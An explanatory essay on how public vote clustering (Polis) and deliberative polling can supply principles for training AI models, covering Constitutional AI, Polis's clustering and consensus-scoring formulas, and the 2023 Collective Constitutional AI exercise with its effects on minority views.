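# Clustering Public Votes and Deliberative Polling as Sources of Values for AI Models

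## Asking the public what an AI model should value

Clustering public votes and deliberative polling are two ways to find out which principles people want an AI model to follow. In a clustering exercise, participants vote on short statements about how the model should behave, and an algorithm groups those who voted alike. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of people, let them learn about the subject and discuss it, and survey them again. Both methods come from democratic politics. AI developers turned to them after they started writing rules for their models, because writing such rules means deciding whose values to include. They hope that people who disagree about a great deal still share some principles, but the methods may not capture what minorities think.

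### How written principles steer a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing, from which it learns statistical patterns. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will most likely complete with "time". Sometimes the most likely continuation is harmful, such as a recipe for anthrax. Developers therefore train the model further to act in line with what people intend or value, an aim researchers call alignment.

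Much of that further training has relied on human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected that no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of so many labels. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train a language model or guide its behaviour.

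The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model that would help with anything and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that such hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each round, and then trained a model on the revised answers.

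That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. A preference model was trained on these choices and the human labels for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeded as before. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

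Sixteen short principles thus determined the results of 182,831 comparisons, so whoever writes the principles has a great deal of influence. Bai and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had chosen theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them.

Developers' documents have grown since then. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanation of how its model Claude should behave and why. Claude uses the text to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

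### Who should write them

Company staff write these documents, with some outside advice. Dozens of employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic asked experts to comment on its constitution, and the company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. This consultation gives the public no vote. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who reviewed the constitution, noted at a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) that Anthropic openly acknowledges its document does not flow "from the governed" as a legal constitution does.

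The best-known argument that good principles are not enough starts from moral disagreement. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes from the political philosopher John Rawls the observation that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Even someone who discovered the one true morality would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination. He instead asks whether there is a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow while the disagreement lasts.

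Gabriel sketches three routes. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. His main candidate is human rights, which some people support because they hold life sacred and others because they promote welfare. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting and discussion. Whichever route a developer takes, Gabriel wants the process to give no party an arbitrary advantage and to include everyone willing to cooperate. He also wants guidance that is concrete and lasting, and some defence against moral errors that a whole society shares. Gabriel (2025) went further in a later talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, and argued that the principles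 which fair processes produce are the appropriate target for alignment.

There are also more practical reasons to ask the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the people a harm hits hardest are well placed to recognise it, and that people disagree about what counts as toxic or biased. Their paper reports a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public votes. OpenAI's staff add that greater intelligence alone will not show a model which trade-offs to make between values. Frazier (2026) goes further in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposing that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans pick three constitutions and that companies wanting certain federal contracts be required to train their models on one of them.

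The objections to public input are serious. A popular principle may be a bad one because, as Gabriel himself insists, what people believe can differ from what is right. Participants may also miss effects that appear only at scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a survey of about 1,000 people, gives the example of targeted political persuasion. People who judge single answers have no occasion to think about what happens when a model gives millions of them. These are reasons against letting a vote bind a developer outright, but much weaker reasons against using public judgments as evidence or as a check on what staff have written.

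*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that alignment can reflect majority values "while imposing serious burdens on minorities". Asking the public does nothing by itself to prevent this, and may make it worse if developers simply count votes.

### Counting votes and reasoning together

Democratic theorists have long disagreed about how a group should turn many opinions into one decision. On the aggregative account, democracy is a mechanism for combining individuals' expressed preferences. Peter's *Aggregative democracy* traces this account to the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow. The theory includes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to each vote.

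Problems start when voters have three options. For example, three equally large groups of voters might be deciding whether a model should refuse to answer a risky question, answer with a warning, or answer plainly.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Warn | Plain |
| B | Warn | Plain | Refuse |
| C | Plain | Refuse | Warn |

Two of the three groups prefer refusing over warning, two prefer warning over answering plainly, and two prefer answering plainly over refusing, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow showed more generally that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must break at least one condition that looks very mild.

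The deliberative account puts discussion before the decision. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, its most important characteristic is the requirement to give reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Majority support does not count as such a reason. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argues that discussion also eases the voting problem because it tends to make preferences single-peaked, meaning that people come to see the options as lying along one line and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. In the example, the line runs from caution to permissiveness with warning in the middle, so group C could no longer rank warning last. If C moves warning up to second place, the circle disappears and warning beats each of the other options by two groups to one. *Social choice theory and deliberative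 democracy* also argues that the two traditions can be reconciled, since deliberation can create conditions under which voting gives meaningful results.

Clustering belongs mainly to the aggregative tradition. People vote on short statements, software groups those who voted alike, and organisers look for statements that every group tends to approve. In deliberative polling, which belongs mainly to the deliberative tradition, a representative sample answers a survey, hears balanced information, talks in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the survey again.

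Each method has elements of the other. On Polis, the best-known platform for the clustering approach, participants write statements for one another to vote on, which Huang and colleagues see as an attempt to combine the strengths of both traditions. A deliberative poll ends with a count of participants' answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in a deliberative poll choose among options the organisers fixed in advance, whereas Polis lets participants supply the content but requires little reflection.

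### What "representative" can mean

People who report on these exercises often call the outcome representative, and the word covers at least three different claims.

It can be a claim that participants resemble the population. Revel and Pénigaud call the assumption behind this claim the microcosm hypothesis: a small, well-drawn sample shows what the whole public thinks or, in a deliberative poll, what the public would think after learning and discussing more.

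Representativeness can also mean that the selected statements cover the views participants hold. Clustering exercises usually aim for a slightly different standard, which Revel and Pénigaud describe as a "bridging hypothesis", where a statement is representative if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. Statements can meet this standard without covering participants' views. For example, ten statements that everyone approves may include nothing that a fifth of the participants care about most.

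Lastly, it can be a claim that the trained model behaves as the participants asked. Huang and colleagues define "alignment with public input" as consistency between how a model behaves and how a public wants it to behave, and they acknowledge that they have no direct measure of it.

An attempt to train a model on the public's values can succeed in one respect and fail in others. A perfectly representative group of people can vote on a badly chosen list of statements, and a developer can faithfully train a model on principles that came from an unrepresentative group.

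### Two kinds of minority

"Minority" can refer to opinion or demographics. An opinion minority is a group of people who share a view that most participants do not hold, whatever their demographics. A demographic minority is a group of people who share a trait, such as an ethnicity or disability, that most of the population lacks.

A participant can belong to a demographic minority without belonging to an opinion minority. A blind participant who votes with the majority on every statement about honesty and privacy is one example, at least on those questions. A sighted man from the largest ethnic group is in an opinion minority if he thinks a model should answer every lawful question, however offensive, and most participants disagree. The two kinds of minority can also overlap. Blind participants might hold an uncommon view about how a model should describe images, though the votes would show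 this only if somebody wrote a statement on the subject.

The distinction matters because the usual safeguards use different information about people. Organisers who fill demographic quotas select people by their traits, which does not guarantee that the opinions found in each demographic group will be represented. An algorithm that clusters people by their votes alone has no information about anyone's ethnicity or disability, so it may split a demographic minority whose members disagree across several opinion groups.

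### The inference from votes to a model

Suppose a developer groups people by how they vote on a set of statements, trains a model on the statements that all groups approve, and concludes that the model acts on values the public shares and that minorities are protected. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. **The sample mirrors the public.** Those who took part must resemble those who did not, in their opinions as well as in the traits that organisers can match with quotas.

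2. **The votes express values.** An "agree" has to record something the voter holds, and different voters have to mean roughly the same thing by it. Gabriel cites a 2019 comparison of 84 AI ethics documents whose authors found convergence on words such as "fairness" and substantive divergence over how to interpret them. Votes on short statements could hide disagreement in the same way.

3. **The groups found are real.** They have to reflect lasting differences of outlook. An algorithm that must divide people into groups will do so even where opinion shades off gradually.

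4. **Cross-group approval protects minorities.** Such a rule can keep out a statement that one group detests. It is much less clear that it can bring in a statement that only one group wants, or that it helps a minority too small or too scattered to form a group.

5. **The model follows the result.** Developers concede that models only partly do. OpenAI's explanations include training that lags behind the written rules and behaviour that generalises in unintended ways. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said on the Harvard panel that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time".

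A deliberative poll doesn't use opinion groups or cross-group approval, so it avoids their particular problems. It still depends on the sample, on what the answers mean and on how the model is trained. It also adds the difficulty of giving people with an uncommon view a fair hearing in a small group of strangers, and of keeping that view visible when the organisers add up the answers.

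## How votes become opinion groups and consensus scores

Polis, the platform Anthropic used in 2023 to collect public votes on principles for a model, dates from 2012. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and several other countries have also used it for consultations. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the platform's developers, describes how the software turns votes into opinion groups and a measure of shared approval. The code is open source, so outsiders can check that description. Gelauff (2026) did so in *It Takes Three to Converse*, using the code and the voting records of 119 conversations.

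An organiser opens a conversation with a short prompt and usually adds some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Each participant sees one statement at a time and clicks agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, but nobody can reply to them. Moderators either approve each new statement before others see it or let everything through and remove statements later.

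The calculations use only the votes. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, states on its *Algorithms* page that the software does no language processing. It therefore works in any language, but it cannot detect that two statements are about the same subject.

Small and colleagues illustrate the method with a consultation in Taiwan, begun in 2015, on whether and how the ride-hailing company Uber should operate there. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi and Uber drivers, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The facilitators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements and left out people who had cast very few votes, which reduced the data to 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

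### From votes to a map

The votes form a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Anyone who submits a statement automatically counts as agreeing with it. If moderators reject a statement after people have voted on it, the software sets its column to zero.

Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. The next steps need a complete table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that the statement received. For example, if 60 people agreed with a statement, 30 disagreed and 10 passed, the average is (60 − 30)/100 = 0.3, and everyone who never voted on it gets 0.3.

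Polis also drops participants with fewer than seven votes, who would otherwise clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they tuned it from experience. Gelauff points out that the code makes an exception for people who voted on every statement available to them.

Each participant's votes are now a row of numbers, one for each statement. The Uber conversation had 98 statements, so each participant is a point in a 98-dimensional space. Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to reduce the 98 dimensions to two so that the points can be plotted. PCA works a little like photographing a cloud of points from the angle at which it looks most spread out.

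PCA first subtracts each column's average, which centres the data at zero. It then finds the direction along which participants differ most. Of the directions at right angles to the first, it next finds the one along which they differ most. Each direction is a weighted mix of statements. A participant's scores on the two directions are their coordinates on the map, so people who tend to vote alike appear close together.

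In the Uber conversation, the first direction ran from opponents of the company to its supporters and captured 22% of the variance in the votes. The second related most closely to attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map left out the remaining variance, more than 70%. Some of that is surely noise, such as careless clicks, but some may be real differences of opinion that two dimensions can't show.

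Filling cells with averages has a side effect. When PCA subtracts the column averages, every filled cell becomes zero, so somebody with few votes has a row of mostly zeros and lands near the centre however strong their opinions are. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each participant's position by

√(C / Cp)

where C is the number of statements in the conversation and Cp is the number this participant voted on. Someone who voted on all 100 statements stays where they are. Someone who voted on 25 of the 100 moves out by a factor of √4 = 2, and someone with the minimum of seven votes moves out by a factor of almost 4. Any accident in those seven votes grows by the same factor.

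The developers tried C/Cp without the square root and found that it pushed people out too far. They admit that even the square-root version assumes a participant's first votes are a fair sample of all the votes they might cast. Polis violates this assumption because it tends to show the statements that best separate people first. The developers also found a bug that counted rejected statements as ones everybody had voted on, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

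### From the map to opinion groups

Polis finds groups on the map using K-means, which requires the number of groups, K, to be set in advance. It starts with K provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the points and their groups' centres.

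The software does this in two rounds. In the first it forms 100 small clusters, mainly to cut the amount of data it must send to redraw the map. In the second it combines those clusters into two, three, four and five larger groups, and has to choose among the four results. (Very small conversations have a lower maximum than five.)

It chooses with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated groups are. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own group, and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

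(b − a) / max(a, b)

A point that is on average 1 unit from the other members of its group and 4 units from the members of the nearest other group scores 0.75, and a point on the border between two groups scores about 0. Polis picks the K with the best overall score. The coefficient can't be computed for a single group because it requires a neighbouring group for comparison, so Polis never tests whether the participants form just one group.

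The best K can change while people are still voting, so Polis adopts a new K only after it has come out best four times in a row. Each recalculation also starts from the previous map and group centres, which saves computing time but makes the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number of groups in more than a third of conversations.

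The Uber participants fell into two groups, one for the company and one against it, as anyone following the dispute would have expected. K-means works well in cases like this. Many other clustering methods exist, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* notes that there is no one "right way" to find groups. The developers keep K-means because it is predictable and easy to interpret, although it can find only simple patterns.

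Grossi (2026) argues in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that k-means can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own position, because it minimises the total squared distance between all participants and their group centres. This is most likely to happen to people with unusual views. Polis then includes their votes in the group's agreement rates, even though they may have little in common with its other members. Computer scientists have developed clustering methods with fairness conditions that address this problem, but Polis doesn't use them.

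### Scoring the statements

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement. For a group g and a statement s, the smoothed agreement rate is

P(g, s) = (1 + agrees in g) / (2 + votes in g)

The formula adds 1 and 2 to handle groups with few votes. If nobody in the group has voted on the statement, the rate is one half. If two people have voted and both agreed, the rate is 3/4 rather than 1, because two votes are weak evidence that the whole group agrees.

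Polis uses the rate to find the statements that distinguish a group from everybody else. The representativeness of a statement for a group is

R(g, s) = P(g, s) / P(everyone outside g, s)

An R of 3 means that members of the group are an estimated three times as likely to agree with the statement as other people. Polis calculates the same ratio for disagreement, and it multiplies each ratio by the result of a significance test so that a high ratio based on a few votes doesn't top the list. In Taiwan, the statements most representative of the anti-Uber group were about public safety and unfair competition with taxis, while those of the pro-Uber group praised Uber's service and drivers.

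The second use of the rate matters more for choosing shared principles. A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of its smoothed agreement rates in all the opinion groups:

C(s) = P(g1, s) × P(g2, s) × … for every group

This makes it a bridging score, one that rewards approval from people who otherwise disagree. To see how it differs from an ordinary count, suppose group A has eight people, group B has two, and all ten vote on two statements.

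| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in group A | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Approvals in group B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Overall approval | 70% | 80% |
| Smoothed rate in A | 6/10 = 0.6 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Smoothed rate in B | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.45 | 0.225 |

Statement 2 ranks first by a plain count but falls behind statement 1 under group-aware consensus. Two of the ten people have kept a statement that everyone else approves from ranking first. The developers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, because even one small group united against a statement can keep its score down.

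The same group has much less power to promote a statement. If both members of B approve a third statement and nobody in A does, its score is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, the lowest of the three. But its representativeness for B is 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, so Polis could list it among the statements that set B apart. A developer who copies only the statements with the highest consensus scores will therefore miss what B wants, which an organiser can see by reading the whole report.

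B's ability to block a statement also depends on how many of its members have voted on it. If neither of B's two members had seen statement 2, the statement's agreement rate in B would be one half and its score would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as statement 1's. If B had 20 members and all of them disagreed, the rate would fall to 1/22, or about 0.05. The smoothing therefore limits the effect of having few votes, but it also makes it harder for a group to block a statement if the group is very small or its members did not see the statement.

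The result depends above all on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. If most of the other statements were about a different issue, the map might split the same ten people into two groups of five, each with four people from A and one from B. Statement 2 would then have four approvals out of five in both groups and score 5/7 × 5/7 = 0.51. Statement 1 could have four approvals in one group and three in the other, and score 5/7 × 4/7 = 0.41. Statement 2 would win without anyone changing a vote, because the two people who reject it would no longer form their own group.

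The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups. Procaccia, Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2026) treat this as a basic flaw of measures that use only one fixed division of the participants, and they propose scores that use many possible divisions.

"Consensus" has a second meaning in Polis-related software, which can confuse readers of a report. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents Red Dwarf, a Python version of the Polis calculations, which has a function that selects "consensus" statements by treating all participants as a single group. It keeps statements that a majority supports by a statistically significant margin and ranks them by overall support. Statement 2 ranks above statement 1 on this measure, so a small group's opposition can't block a statement.

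### Which statement comes next

When a conversation contains hundreds of statements, most participants vote on only some of them, and the platform has to decide which. Polis uses a rule for this, known as statement routing, which draws the next statement at random but gives some statements a higher chance than others. The chance is proportional to the statement's priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

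Here a is the smoothed agreement rate among all participants and p is the smoothed pass rate. E is the statement's extremity, or how far from the centre of the map a participant would be placed if their only vote were to agree with it. S is the number of votes the statement has received.

The first factor favours statements that might win broad support. The second penalises statements that many people pass on, which may be unclear or irrelevant. The third favours statements that help to locate people on the map. The last favours new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1. Squaring the product magnifies these differences.

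The rule favors agreement over disagreement. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agreements and no other votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. A less lopsided example is closer to the position of an opinion minority. If two of the first ten voters agree with one statement and eight of ten agree with another, the smoothed rates are 3/12 and 9/12, and the less popular statement has a ninth of the priority at equal extremity. To make up the difference, it would have to separate people sharply enough to make its factor (1 + E) three times as large as the other statement's.

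Passes from the first few people may also lower a statement's priority so far that hardly anyone else sees it. This could happen to a statement that needs specialist knowledge. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a continuing discussion about whether people pass on expert opinions merely because of their technical language.

The rule did not apply to every conversation. All statements had equal priority until January 2018, including during the Uber consultation, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Anyone comparing results from two conversations therefore needs to know when they took place.

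### What the method assumes about votes

The calculations work on any table of votes, but the results are meaningful only if the voters meet several conditions.

1. Two dimensions are enough to describe how participants differ. PCA keeps the directions along which votes vary most, and a statement on which few people dissent varies little. If everyone votes agree or disagree and a share q disagrees, the variance is 4q(1 − q). That is 1 for an even split but only 0.19 when 5% disagree. A small minority therefore has little influence on the map unless the same people dissent together on many statements. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for the two-valued data that votes mostly are.

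2. There are at least two opinion groups. Where there are none, the consensus score rewards agreement across a line that may mean nothing to the participants.

3. Missing votes resemble the votes people cast. Filling a cell with the average presumes that those who didn't see a statement would have voted much like those who did. Yet people who come early never see later statements unless they return, and routing makes the gaps less random still. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". Grossi also has a democratic objection, which is that filling a cell attributes an opinion to someone who never expressed it.

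4. A pass lies halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. In practice someone may pass because they are torn, because they don't care or because they don't understand the statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* even displays passes in the same colour as statements a participant never saw. The consensus score handles them differently again. Passes count as votes but not as agreement, so a group with four agrees and four passes gets the same rate, one half, as a group with four agrees and four disagrees.

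5. Every statement counts alike. Participants can't indicate that a statement matters greatly to them, though Small and colleagues planned to add such an option. Repetition causes a related problem. As a conversation grows, people increasingly submit statements that duplicate earlier ones, and a subject with ten wordings fills ten columns of the matrix while an equally important subject may fill one.

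The first and last assumptions are riskiest for an opinion minority whose members share one strong conviction and otherwise vote like everyone else. One unusual vote among a hundred will hardly move them on the map, so they are unlikely to become a group, and without a group they have no veto. Organisers can at least test how much some of the choices matter. Gelauff recommends that they run their own analysis after voting closes, when they can clean the data and decide deliberately how to form the groups.

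### Does agreement amount to consensus?

Even with perfect grouping, a high score means only that many people in every group clicked "agree" on the same sentence. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, doubts that this deserves to be called consensus. His association tried Polis once and gave it up, partly because of data protection worries. His main reason, according to *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), was that the statements in the trial had no substantive connection with one another, so he could not see what the participants had reached a consensus about. He believes people can reach consensus only by talking in person.

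Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, develops this into a criticism of the whole approach, drawing on press coverage and the developers' talks and papers. In the older view, people reach consensus by discussing a problem. The developers instead talk about "surfacing" or "finding" it, as though it were already in the data for an algorithm to uncover. Connor argues that this produces "illusions of consensus" because it detaches opinions from the conflicts and relationships in which people form them.

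Simple arithmetic supports de la Rive Box. If four statements each win 75% approval, it is possible that no participant approves all four, since a different quarter of the participants could reject each one. A list of popular statements can therefore be one that no participant would accept as a whole. The votes also do not settle what to do when two approved statements conflict. Most people might agree that a model should protect privacy and prevent harm, but still disagree about whether it should report a user who describes a crime.

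The case against Polis has weaker evidence behind it. It starts from one association's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism of the same kind. Popular statements can also fit together well. Connor reproduces the ten with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and half of them are about cable and internet service. One statement, which 606 people agreed with and 25 disagreed with, called for more choice of internet provider, a request clear enough that a local government could act on it.

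Vagueness seems a more serious danger than disconnection. When the developers of Polis later prompted Anthropic's Claude to write new statements likely to win consensus in Bowling Green, it produced sentences about wanting a safe and thriving community. The researchers couldn't ask residents to vote on them, but people on every side of a planning dispute could easily agree with them. Principles for an AI model are more like those sentences than like a complaint about broadband prices, so high agreement on them is harder to interpret.

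In the Uber conversation, agreement depended heavily on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve. Small and colleagues see this as a strength, because participants can keep rewording an idea until both sides accept it. Sometimes the new wording identifies a real shared aim, such as compulsory insurance for drivers, which both groups strongly favoured. Rewording can also win approval by leaving out whatever people disagreed about, and the score is the same in either case.

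The developers can reply to de la Rive Box that they never meant the votes to be the last step. Small and colleagues describe the output as a map of opinion "to be fed to subsequent processes". According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, organisers usually pass the results, including divisive statements, to a dialogue among citizens, interested parties or decision-makers. In Taiwan, face-to-face talks came between the online votes and the law. The in-person discussion that de la Rive Box wanted would then be the next stage of the process rather than an alternative to it.

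This reply is convincing when the later stage takes place. But a developer who turns the highest-scoring statements directly into training principles skips that stage, so participants get no chance to resolve conflicts between the statements or argue for a view that only one group holds.

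## Collective Constitutional AI: a model trained on public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the statements with the highest group-aware consensus into a constitution and trained a model on it. They announced the results that October and published a full paper in 2024. Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier language model trained on principles collected from the public. This model was for research and was not a product. Caputo notes that Claude itself still had its Anthropic-written constitution when the *New York Times* reported on the exercise.

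The researchers released their data, code and a list of the judgement calls they made, so outsiders can trace the public's statements from submission to training and see who made which choices.

### Who took part

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers relied on the company's tools for tracking demographics, so they could not include race. They considered recruiting through social media or groups such as Black in AI, but decided that a representative US sample was a manageable first step.

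The researchers then filtered the sample with two multiple-choice questions, one about which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month and one about what news articles they had read in the last four months. Only people who selected generative AI in both answers could take part. They added this filter because participants in their pilots had submitted confused and off-topic statements, including a rambling one about going on vacation.

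Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But participants had to have recently both read about generative AI and talked about it, which is a much stricter condition. The filter probably excluded many of the 58% as well as everyone who had not heard of ChatGPT. People who took little interest in AI in 2023 may want different things from it, and demographic quotas can't correct for their absence.

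The researchers also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, because they were worried about privacy and did not want to claim that their participants spoke for particular groups. These are decent reasons, but without a breakdown, the published analysis can't show whether any demographic minority voted differently from everyone else.

### What they voted on

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them had often misunderstood the task. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The rest covered a wider range, from being as helpful as possible to protecting free speech even when the content is offensive. The organisers tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial.

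Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, and they could stop after 40. They cast 38,252 votes in total. The researchers give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 divided by 1,002 is 38. (Dividing by the number of statements submitted does give 34, which may explain the slip.)

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation reduced these to 275. According to the 2023 blog post by Huang and colleagues, CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. Its moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, as well as requests that were technically infeasible or about product features. When possible, they rewrote statements instead. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

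An average participant voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements.

Most of these removals seem harmless, but the ones for infeasibility are harder to defend. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. But whether a model should inform on its users is a question about values that people could have voted on, and a model that can send email could act on the answer.

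The seed statements also seem to have mattered more than the researchers believed. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But their own lists show that nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine were among the seven seeds that drew on Anthropic's constitution. None of the eight controversial seeds was included, although a similar principle about conspiracy theories was.

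Nine of the "public" principles, about an eighth of the total, contain ideas that the organisers had put forward themselves as seed statements. Participants approved all nine, and other people had submitted almost the same idea for several of them, so the seeds didn't force anything unwanted on the public.

### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, so each statement's group-aware consensus score was the agreement rate in one group multiplied by the rate in the other. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

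The researchers set the cutoff score so that the selected statements would match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. Two people independently split the public's statements into distinct ideas, and the researchers took statements from the top of the ranked list until those also contained 95. This put the cutoff at 0.723, a score that a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

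The researchers made this choice because they knew their training method worked with a constitution of roughly that length and density, and they did not want to risk a very different one. They acknowledged that no threshold was the "true" one. But whether a public statement was included depended on how many ideas Anthropic's staff had put in the company's constitution. If that constitution had contained 120 ideas, the same votes would have produced a longer public constitution with a lower threshold.

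The researchers mention that they could have avoided a cut-off by keeping every statement and making the high-scoring ones more likely to come up during training. Less popular views would then have had a little influence instead of none.

Next, three people merged statements that said similar things. For example, they combined these three:

- "The AI should not say racist or sexist things"
- "AI should not encourage racism"
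- "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference"

The result was a single instruction to prefer the response that least expresses or encourages racism or sexism, or least discriminates by race or sexual preference. No participant voted on that combined wording, though probably few people who liked all three original statements would object to it.

Merging similar statements changes how much weight each subject gets. Constitutional AI draws principles at random during training, so a subject with ten principles has more influence than one with a single principle. The researchers reduced ten participant statements about objectivity and lack of bias to four principles, and three about access for people with disabilities to one. In their blog post, Huang and colleagues conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and they were unsure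 whether they had made the right choice. Merging helps a minority with an unusual concern, because its one principle is drawn more often when popular subjects have fewer principles.

The last step was to reword each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed the meaning, because a standard that a model should meet became a quantity that training tries to maximise. Someone can want a respectful chatbot without wanting training to always favour the more deferential of two respectful answers.

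In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared principles from several sources to see which work best in training. They left out the public constitution because researchers had modified the public's statements, and used some of the originals instead.

### What divided the participants

The published chart of the two opinion groups shows 708 people in Group A and 386, a little over a third of the total, in Group B. The total is 1,094 rather than 1,002 because the chart uses the raw data, from before the researchers removed invalid participants.

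Caputo identifies two points on which the groups strongly disagreed: whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and whether it should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. The organisers had supplied both statements as seeds. This is a good argument for including controversial seeds, because the public might have looked more united than it was if participants had supplied all the statements.

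On most statements people did agree. The researchers measured division with a polarisation index:

1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The measure of disagreement is 1 when equal numbers of people agree and disagree with a statement, and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development could therefore "transcend partisan divides".

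That seems too optimistic, given what people agreed on. The final constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Sentences like these are unlikely to divide people along party lines.

The statements that failed are more informative than those that passed. Some failed because they had little support overall, including proposals that AI should have emotion, that it should not give advice, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the collective good above individual rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

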